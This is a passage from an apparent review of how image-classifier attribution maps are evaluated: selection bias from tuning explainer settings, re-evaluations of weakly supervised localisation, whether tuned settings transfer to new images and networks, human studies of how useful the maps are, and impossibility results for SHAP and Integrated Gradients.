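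| Settings tried | $c_K$ | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 2,592 | 3.5 | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

All of this gain is illusory, since the settings are equally good by assumption. The number of images affects the bias much more than the number of settings does. Increasing the settings from 30 to 2,592 less than doubles the bias, while reducing the images from 10,000 to 100 multiplies it by ten.

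The real effect is usually smaller than this, partly because every setting is scored on the same images. An easy photograph raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any setting to win. If the scores of any two settings have a correlation of $\rho$ across images, the shared part of the error cancels out of the competition and the apparent gain shrinks to

$$c_K\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

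With $\rho = 0.9$, the 0.070 in the table becomes 0.022.

The bias is also smaller when settings are similar. LRP with $\gamma = 0.1$ and LRP with $\gamma = 0.25$ may produce nearly the same map. If so, their errors are also nearly the same, and the two count as little more than one candidate. If the 2,592 settings behaved like 100 distinct ones, $c_K$ would be 2.5.

Finally, some settings are better than others. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error in the set, so the formula for equally good settings gives an upper limit on that error. A setting that is far ahead wins with or without luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes selection bias as mainly a small-sample problem because it becomes negligible once a leader has emerged.

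Small selection biases can still add up. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) warns that the bias is likely to compound when someone makes several selections in a row. This applies to a researcher who picks the LRP rule, then the layers, then a way of combining the colour channels, each time by the best score on the same 100 images.

### Choosing on some images and reporting on others

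Choosing a setting on one set of images and reporting its score on another gives an unbiased estimate of its average score, because the new images had no influence on the choice. Møller and colleagues did this when they tested Ra-NEM on photographs it hadn't trained on, but Arras and colleagues chose explainer settings on the same questions they used for the final scores.

Tuning on some images and testing on others doesn't guarantee a good choice of setting. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that a further level of cross-validation can remove the bias from the performance estimate, but the selection itself may still have overfitted and picked a poor candidate. Held-out images will give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, even if a better one lost by chance.

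The comparison with the default setting should use paired differences. For each test image $i$, let $d_i$ be the tuned setting's score minus the default's. A 95% interval for the gain is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences. If both settings have a spread of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, then $s_d = 0.2\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.09$. On 1,000 images the interval is ±0.006. Treating the two averages as unrelated would give ±0.018, which is too wide to detect a gain of 0.01.

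### Four years of progress that disappeared

The closest large test of tuned methods against equally tuned rivals comes from a neighbouring field, *weakly supervised object localisation*. There, a network learns from photographs with only class labels, such as "duck", and then must show where the duck is. The standard method is the *class activation map* (CAM) of 2016, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by the weight that the final layer gives it for the class. A threshold turns the map into a region, and a box around the region gives the object's predicted location.

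CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's head. Later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object, and their published results improved steadily. On a standard set of bird photographs, the share of images with both the right class and a good bounding box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argued that much of this progress was illusory. The later methods had extra settings, which researchers could choose only by knowing where the objects were. One team set the threshold after looking at a few example results, and others compared settings on the test set. Tuning therefore made indirect use of location labels, which the task forbids, and it helped some methods more than others.

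Choe and colleagues think that some leakage is unavoidable, because class labels can't show that the lake isn't part of the duck. If water is stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are, any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. They therefore allowed a fixed amount of location information and gave every method the same. They divided each of three datasets into

- training images with class labels only
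- a separate tuning set with boxes or outlines (10,000 images for ImageNet, 1,000 for birds and 2,500 for OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs)
- test images for the final score only.

For each method, network and dataset, they drew 30 random combinations of settings, trained a network with each, and kept the one that did best on the tuning set. With six methods, three networks and three datasets, this took 1,620 training runs and about 9,000 hours of GPU time. They also scored every method at its own best threshold, so that none had the advantage of a better-chosen one.

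CAM averaged 63.8 over the nine combinations of network and dataset. The table shows how many points each later method scored above or below CAM. The last column comes from an extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), in which CAM averaged 64.5.

| Method | What it adds to CAM | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
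| Hide-and-Seek | Hides random patches during training | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | Erases the top region, so that a second classifier must use the rest | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | Trains on foreground masks that the network makes itself | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | Drops the highest-scoring internal features at random | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | Pastes patches of one training image into another | +0.1 | −0.5 |

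The best later method gained 0.2 points in the first version, and none gained anything in the extended one. The tables have no error bars, but for one network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a 0.2-point lead is very weak evidence of a real improvement. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reprints a further version with the same outcome, in which CAM averages 61.2 and CutMix is next at 60.9.

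The individual results vary much more than the averages. In the first version, Hide-and-Seek beat CAM by 5.2 points on birds with one network and lost by 4.4 with another. The original papers had tested on combinations of network and dataset that hardly overlapped, so each could report a real improvement that didn't hold elsewhere.

The first version also illustrates selection bias. Choe and colleagues kept each network from the point in training when it did best on the tuning set. They later judged this a mistake, because localisation scores fluctuate so much early in training that the peak is mostly noise. The extended version uses the final state of each network. It also changes the scoring, by averaging over looser and stricter definitions of a good box and by using outlines for the birds, so we can't separate the effects of these changes.

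Equal tuning budgets can also favor some methods. CAM has two settings and SPG has eight, so 30 random trials cover CAM's possible combinations far more thoroughly. In the first version, 43% of the ACoL runs and 37% of the SPG runs on birds failed to train properly, which left those methods with fewer usable trials. A larger budget might have helped them. But people who use these methods also have limited budgets, so it is fair to compare what each method achieves with the same effort.

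Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, accept the result but object that the protocol still uses information practitioners don't have, namely boxes for the tuning images and the best threshold on the test images. They instead use existing software to propose rough boxes for the tuning images, then choose both the network and the threshold with these. They report accuracy comparable to that with hand-drawn boxes, so a noisy reference can be good enough for ranking settings. They also found that some later researchers still select their models on the test set.

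### Do the best settings stay the best?

Choe and colleagues checked whether the 30 combinations ranked the same on the tuning and test images. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Across methods, networks and datasets, tau ranged from 0.41 to 1.00 in the first version of the paper and from 0.87 to 1.00 in the extended version. A tau of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs kept their order.

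This is good evidence that settings carry over to new images of the same classes, though the test is fairly easy. The combinations included learning rates from almost zero to so high that training breaks down, and any sample of images will separate a hopeless setting from a decent one. Ranking the best five, which matters at the end of a search, is much harder.

### What carries over to explainers?

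The main lessons about procedure apply directly here. Unequal tuning can produce a lead by itself, a fixed threshold can favour maps of one shape, and a method that wins with one network may lose with another. The extended study also tunes unequally, on a small scale. It compares several explainers on OpenImages, where CAM scores 60.5, Integrated Gradients 57.5 and the plain gradient 54.8, but it computes all the maps on networks chosen because CAM did well on them, which may account for part of CAM's lead.

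A good score doesn't mean the same thing for attribution maps as it does for object localisation. In localisation the box is the right answer by definition, but a faithful map can fall outside it, as the boat classifier's did. Testing on held-out images protects against gains that come from luck, but not against a metric that rewards the wrong thing. If someone tunes an explainer until the boat classifier's maps fall on the hull, they will probably fall on the hull in new photographs too, and the gain will pass every statistical test.

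Two of the study's baselines show that a localisation score may have little to do with the model. A fixed blob in the centre of every image averaged 52.3. A network trained directly on the tuning images, with their boxes and outlines as targets, averaged 75.7, almost 12 points more than CAM. This network had learned to find objects without explaining any classifier. An explainer with enough adjustable settings could also shift towards finding objects if the search rewards only agreement with masks.

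### Direct evidence on explainers

There is little direct evidence on whether tuned explainer settings transfer. The most relevant study is by Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They compared nine explainers on 12 ImageNet networks. Five of the networks were ordinary, and five were adversarially trained versions of the same designs. For each network, the researchers tuned four of the explainers by grid search on 250 images, then scored all nine on 2,000 others. These were the best settings for three of the four:

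| Setting | Default | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation, optimisation steps | 500 | 400–500 | 10 |
| RISE, cells along each side of a mask | 7 | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| RISE, number of masks | 8,000 | 7,000–8,000 | 4,000–8,000 |
| LIME, number of superpixels | 50 | 40–50 | 20–50 |

Other researchers had chosen the defaults on ordinary networks, where they were at or near the optimum, but they were often far from it for the other networks. So settings seem to transfer better between network designs than between training methods. For Meaningful Perturbation, Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, tuning selected 10 steps for all five adversarially trained networks, which is too consistent to be luck. The result is also a little suspicious, because the search has barely begun after 10 steps and the paper doesn't name the metric that the tuning maximised.

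Other differences in the table are probably due to luck. The RISE grid had 105 combinations. With 250 images and a spread of 0.2, the formula for independent errors gives an apparent gain of about 0.03 from chance alone. Extra masks should only make a RISE map less noisy, so there is no obvious reason for 7,000 masks to beat 10,000.

Tuning didn't change which explainers ranked highest. Grad-CAM, which wasn't tuned, tied with RISE for the best average rank over four metrics, and Meaningful Perturbation came last. The main comparison gives only tuned scores, so it doesn't show how much any explainer gained over its defaults on the test images.

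Whether a gain on one metric transfers to another depends on how closely the two metrics are related. Across the maps in this study, the pointing game had a correlation of 0.82 with a box-based localisation metric, but the correlations of these two metrics with deletion and insertion ranged from −0.10 to 0.18. Using the box-based metric to confirm a gain from tuning for the pointing game therefore tests little that is new. Zhou and Shah's optimised rankings fit the same pattern, keeping their lead on a metric close to the target but losing it on single deletion.

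Recent work on other kinds of explanation offers definitions that would suit explainers. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) studies the written reasoning of language models. It optimises a model for one faithfulness metric and measures the change in metrics that it kept out of the optimisation. For explainer settings $\theta_i$ tuned on metric $q_i$, with default settings $\theta_0$, the equivalent is

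$$\text{gain transfer}(i \to j) = q_j(\theta_i) - q_j(\theta_0)$$

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task, is still faithful on a different version of the dataset it was found on. It compares the circuit with one found directly on the target version, and counts the transfer as a failure only if the shortfall is larger than the variation from resampling the test data (a median of 5.6 percentage points). Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other. The same check would be worth running on explainer settings tuned on photographs and used on X-rays.

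### A tuning protocol, with an example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether LRP gives better maps than Integrated Gradients for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Fix the metric first.** Here it is deletion with 502 pixels per step, replaced by the mean colour of the image. The researcher writes this down before computing any maps and doesn't change it. Meta-evaluation can help to rule out an erratic metric at this stage.
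2. **Split the images.** There are 1,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing, with no near-duplicates across the two. A claim about new classes would require test classes that are absent from the tuning set.
3. **Give each explainer the same budget.** Each gets 30 random combinations from wide ranges, and its default settings count as one of the 30. This takes about 3 million model runs per explainer. The researcher also reports how many settings each explainer has, because equal trials can still be unequal. Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials per search, which had to cover four variables for PatternLocal but only one for LIME.
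4. **Include baselines.** The default settings show what tuning added, and a random ranking shows what any order of removal would achieve. Gjølbye and colleagues also included edge filters.
5. **Keep one metric out of the search.** It should come from a different family or test a different claim. Here it is single deletion on patches, with the fine-tuned network of Hesse and colleagues.
6. **Score the test images once**, and report paired differences with intervals.

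The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Explainer | Deletion, tuning images (lower is better) | Deletion, test images | Single deletion, test images (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.00 |
| LRP, default | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.21 |
| LRP, tuned | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients, default | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, tuned | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.23 |

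If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.09, each comparison on the test images has an interval of about ±0.004. Tuning improved LRP's deletion score by 0.020 on these images and 0.024 on the tuning images, so most of the gain carries over to new images. Tuned LRP also beats default Integrated Gradients by 0.016, which would look like a clear win in a paper. Its lead over tuned Integrated Gradients is 0.003, which is within the interval.

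Tuning did not improve LRP on single deletion, so its gain may be specific to incremental deletion. Integrated Gradients improved on both metrics, which makes its gain more credible. To test whether the tuned settings help beyond this ResNet-50, the researcher can apply them unchanged to a second network and compare them with the defaults there. The two networks' raw scores aren't comparable, because a network's average deletion score correlates with its average confidence (0.88 in the study by Nourelahi and colleagues).

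## Do maps with better scores help people more?

Testing on new images can show that a tuned explainer really does score better, but only an experiment with people can show whether its maps have become more useful. Researchers have mostly tested usefulness on four kinds of task:

- *Spotting errors.* The person sees a model's prediction with its map and decides whether the prediction is right.
- *Predicting the model's output.* The person studies some predictions and maps, then guesses what the model will do with new inputs.
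- *Finding a spurious cue.* The person has to notice that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.
- *Making a decision.* The person does a task of their own, such as recognising an emotion, and the researcher measures whether the map makes them faster or more accurate.

Most of the direct evidence dates from 2021 and 2022 and concerns image classifiers that are now old.

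### Is this a lorikeet?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Each person saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and answered yes or no. Most also saw one kind of explanation. Some saw maps from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw maps from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. A further group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph being judged.

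The test photographs were a mix of correctly labelled, mislabelled and adversarially altered images. People answered correctly this often:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | **61.7%** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | **61.7%** |
| Three similar photographs | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people who saw EP maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation.

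The most informative comparison is with the salient-object detector, whose maps contain no information about the classifier. People did about as well with those maps as with Grad-CAM, so learning what the network used seems to explain little of any benefit they got from heatmaps on this task.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether a map's score on each of three localisation metrics correlated with the share of people who judged the label correctly. They used 150 correctly labelled photographs per dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a box-based metric. For EP on ImageNet, and for both methods on the dog dataset, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

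These correlations probably underestimate the true ones, because only about two people judged each photograph with each explanation. Suppose the share of people who would accept the label averages 0.8 across photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With two people per photograph, a true correlation of 0.35, which is still weak, would show up as about 0.22. All the photographs in this analysis also had correct labels, so a map that merely made people more trusting would have looked useful.

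A more basic limitation is that each correlation is calculated across photographs for a single explainer. It shows, for example, whether Grad-CAM helps people more on the photographs where it scores well. It doesn't show whether explainers or settings with higher *average* scores help people more, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw similar photographs got 76.7% right, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps got 68.0%. Even if all 330 answers were independent, this gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors, so it is at best weak evidence that the photographs helped experts more.

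### Maps that make wrong answers convincing

People may also trust a prediction more because it comes with a map. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction. With Grad-CAM on bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

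In a harder task, people saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, one for each of four possible species, without the species names. They picked the map for the true species 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time, about the rate of guessing, when it was wrong. When asked instead which species the *network* had chosen, people answered correctly for 53.6% of its wrong predictions, about twice the rate of guessing.

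So people did learn something about the network from the maps, but not whether it was correct. We should expect this from a faithful map, because it shows the evidence behind a prediction, and a person who can't tell two species of sparrow apart can't judge that evidence.

For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence and three localisation metrics (the pointing game, its energy version and IoU). Again, the comparison is between images rather than explainers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, on the grounds that such ratings are unreliable. If so, noisy ratings would have weakened this correlation too.

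### Recognising a face from a few pixels

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) tested people and a neural network on the same partial versions of ten photographs of happy or angry faces. Each version showed only the pixels that an explainer ranked highest, starting with 5% of the image and increasing to 60%. At each stage, 62 people said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. The network also classified the face at each stage, as in an insertion metric.

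The explanation methods were the plain gradient, LRP and Guided Backprop, all at their default settings. People did best with Guided Backprop, then LRP, then the gradient, and the differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. No method was clearly best when judged by the network's own predictions.

The paper's title says the two kinds of metric are "not correlated", but the paper reports no correlation coefficient. With only three explainers, a coefficient would mean very little anyway. The human ranking may look steadier partly because it averages 62 people's answers to each image, while the network gives only one answer per image.

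The human ranking is also a doubtful measure of explanation quality, because the experiment measures how well people recognise a face from the selected pixels, not whether they understand the classifier. Guided Backprop tends to preserve the edges in a picture, and its maps barely changed when the randomisation test made the network's weights random. Edges are what a person needs to recognise a smile, so Guided Backprop might do well in the human experiment even with an untrained network. The researchers also recorded how long people took, but give no results for it.

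### Learning to predict a network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is the study that comes closest to testing understanding. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted the network's output for seven new images *without* maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching the person anything.

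The score for an explainer after $K$ training images is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without maps}}$$

and the overall *utility* summarises this over the three sessions. A value above 1 means that the maps helped. One group saw maps from a model of human visual attention that ignores the classifier, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay closer attention.

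The researchers used three scenarios. In the first, a network used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that differ in details such as veins and edges. The third used a ResNet-50's predictions for kit foxes and red foxes, and half of those predictions were wrong.

| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
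| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | **1.00** |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky scenario, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's outputs in the last session, against 62.9% for people without maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps for huskies, as were gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The type of explanation accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in people's scores for huskies (effect size 0.089) and 4% for leaves (0.042).

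The maps that ignored the classifier were little or no help in any scenario, so the gains on huskies and leaves seem to come from information about the classifier. The best explainer also depended on the task. Grad-CAM's coarse maps probably suit large cues such as a snowy background, while gradient saliency's fine detail may suit the veins of a leaf.

Colin and colleagues compared utility with scores on the deletion metric and found a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful explanation methods were among the most faithful by this measure. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which uses the same experiments, adds that insertion and μFidelity predicted utility no better.

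This is the only one of these studies to compare average scores across several explainers, but it has only six per scenario. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderate positive relationship could easily go undetected. The fox scenario adds little evidence because none of the explainers helped people there. The deletion scores also depend on the replacement value, and changing it can change how the explainers rank.

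The researchers offer another reason for the failure on foxes. A map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If two species differ in the shape of their ears, a highlighted ear doesn't tell anyone whether the network responds to its length, width or colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful when those regions looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but there are only three scenarios, and the fox photographs differ from the others in many ways.

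### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

The copyright watermark on the horse photographs suggests that maps can expose a cue nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well maps do this. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, with a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background added to one class as an artificial cue. They also trained normal networks that ignored these cues, and confirmed the difference by checking whether adding the cues to new images changed the predictions.

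They compared maps with a similarity index that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant network, tagged X-ray, compared with a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | **0.81** |
| Normal network, tagged X-ray, compared with the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
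| Cue-reliant and normal networks, untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also mark it when the network doesn't (second row), almost as strongly for some explainers. Someone choosing the explainer that best marks known cues would pick Guided Backprop, which also marks the tag most strongly when the network doesn't use it. None of the explainers reliably revealed the blurred background.

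The third row simulates a user who has no tagged images to inspect, and the researchers conclude that the maps give this user no useful warning. The low values for the first three explainers mean that the two networks' maps differed, but this doesn't help much, since maps from two normal networks might differ too, and a user normally has only one network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, and argues that some explainers may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But even if a computer can separate the two sets of maps, a person looking at one set may notice nothing.

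Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group had a warning about possible spurious cues and the other didn't. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. These were the median ratings:

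| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Cue-reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Cue-reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the cue-reliant network. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't know about the cue. That is fair if success means rejecting the network, but it slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect. Without a warning, people using SmoothGrad gave the cue-reliant network a 3 and the normal network a 4, while people with no explanation gave both a 4. The paper marks the 3 as statistically significant. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the network.

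The horse watermark is consistent with these results, because it was visible in the photographs whose maps revealed it. Maps can suggest that a visible cue matters if someone looks at images that contain it, and changing the images can then show whether it does.

### Prompting for a cat and highlighting a dog

Recent work extends the question to models that connect images with text, such as CLIP, which represents a picture and a caption as vectors and scores how well they match. A map for the prompt "cat" shows which parts of the picture raise that score. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Hallucinations* that such a map often highlights a dog when the picture contains no cat.

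They trace this to the text vectors, which overlap. The average cosine similarity between the names of two ImageNet classes is 0.59, and no pair of names has a similarity of zero. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", and the explainer is linear in the text vector, then

$$\text{map}_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \cdot \text{map}_{\text{dog}} + \text{map of what is specific to "cat"}$$

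Their correction, OSP, removes the parts of the "cat" vector that overlap with a list of distracting concepts before computing the map. They report, based partly on a user study, that this makes the maps more reliable to interpret.

OSP changes the prompt's vector rather than the explainer's settings, so this isn't a test of tuning. But it does show why a more useful map isn't always a more faithful one. If the text vectors for "cat" and "dog" overlap, a dog in the image raises the model's score for "cat". The uncorrected map may therefore be faithful to that score, while the corrected map describes a slightly different score, which is probably closer to what people want to know.

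### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot tell anyone

The failures so far could be the fault of the people, the display or the task. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that holds even for a perfect reader of the map. They consider a user who wants to know how the output will respond if one feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$. The theorem covers explainers with two properties:

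- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the reference data: $\sum_j a_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Plain gradients don't, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

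The problem appears even in a model with one feature. If the actual input is 1 and the reference input is 0, completeness fixes the feature's score at $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the function's values at other inputs.

| Model | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Effect of raising $x$ to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises by 0.1 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | Output falls by 0.1 |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then constant | 1 | No change |

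Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell these models apart, so a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature will raise the output. A similar construction shows that a score of zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's outcome.

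The proof generalises the example by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution value. It assumes that the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about, so that changing the model there can change the attribution. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a suitable piecewise linear function outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

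The theorem states the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to choose between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models of the first kind, and *sensitivity* is the lowest over all models of the second kind. For every possible test,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, so no test can beat a coin toss on this measure. The result holds for any reference that meets the first assumption, so choosing a better reference in advance doesn't avoid it.

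This is a worst-case result, and real networks may be easier to interpret than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem is also common. For a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict which way the output would move when a feature changed, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image results are weak evidence about heatmaps, though, because the researchers changed one pixel at a time, and people usually read a heatmap by its regions.

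The theorem also counters an earlier complaint about gradients, that they give the input of $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ a score of zero at $x = 2$. Zero is the right score for someone who wants to know whether a small change in $x$ would affect the output, though it looks wrong as an explanation of what raised the output from its reference level.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a different result, about ranking correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model from one training run may rely on the first and the model from another on the second. A ranking faithful to each model has to change between the runs, so it can't also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked.

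### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' way out of their own theorem is to define the question precisely and put it to the model. To find out whether a feature matters within a range, change it at random within that range $n$ times and check whether the output ever moves by at least $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and if the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, it detects a real effect with probability at least

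$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs of the model give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features have to change together. The paper's figure for ten features is roughly 20,000 runs. That matches the formula if each extra feature multiplies the chance of a hit by 0.4, since $0.4^{10}$ is about 1 in 10,000.

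Random changes to an input waste model runs when there is already a specific feature to test. Testing the effect of a watermark on a horse picture took one new run, with the watermark edited out. A loan applicant who wants to know whether correcting a record would lower the risk score can also get an exact answer by having the model rerun with the corrected record. Maps are still useful for finding features to test, because nobody can try every combination of pixels.

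### Does a weak correlation count against a faithfulness metric?

Colin and colleagues suggest that faithfulness metrics may no longer be suitable for advancing the field, because the metrics didn't predict how much attribution maps helped people. This conclusion is partly right but goes too far.

A faithful map can easily fail to help people. Colin and colleagues note that a complete list of a network's parameters describes it perfectly, but people learn nothing from it. The network may also rely on features that people don't recognise. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people who expect a network to use the same features as they do may accept a wrong map and reject a right one. The map may also be hard to read because the colours are confusing or the important pixels are too scattered to see.

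Unfaithful maps can also help people. The salient-object detector helped people check labels as well as Grad-CAM did, and an explainer that only kept the edges would probably do well on the face task. These tasks don't require any information about the model, so a map's usefulness on them can't validate a faithfulness metric.

Asking people to predict the network's output is a better test, since a map that describes the network wrongly should teach them the wrong rule. If a map helps people predict the output, that is decent evidence that it is faithful, particularly when maps that ignore the classifier don't help, as in Grad-CAM's result on huskies. A map's failure to help is much weaker evidence that it is unfaithful, because it may have been accurate but unreadable.

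A weak correlation with usefulness doesn't invalidate a metric meant only to measure faithfulness. It does count against using the metric to choose maps for people, as papers often do when they present a lower deletion score as progress towards understandable AI. The evidence against this use is still thin, because these studies compared usefulness with localisation metrics, deletion, insertion and μFidelity, but not with later metrics designed to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, such as single deletion on a fine-tuned network.

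### Nobody seems to have tested tuning on people

Apparently no study has shown people the same explainer's maps before and after tuning its settings. Biessmann and Refiano used only default settings, and Nguyen and colleagues ran EP with the settings its inventors recommended. After a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues also dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because the maps looked too noisy to be useful, although some of these explainers helped people in the leaf scenario.

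Such a study would need more people than most of these studies had. In the ImageNet experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy across people was about 8 percentage points. With that much variation, a study with 30 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points. Replacing Grad-CAM with EP, a completely different explainer, changed accuracy by only 1.3 points, and tuning one explainer would probably change it less. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points equally reliably takes about 450 people per group.

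That study would be affordable. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, so two groups of 450 would cost about $1,260 at the same rate. A task like the husky scenario would need fewer people, because the choice of explainer made a much larger difference there. Adding a third group whose maps ignore the model would show whether any gain comes from the maps' information about the network or only from their appearance.
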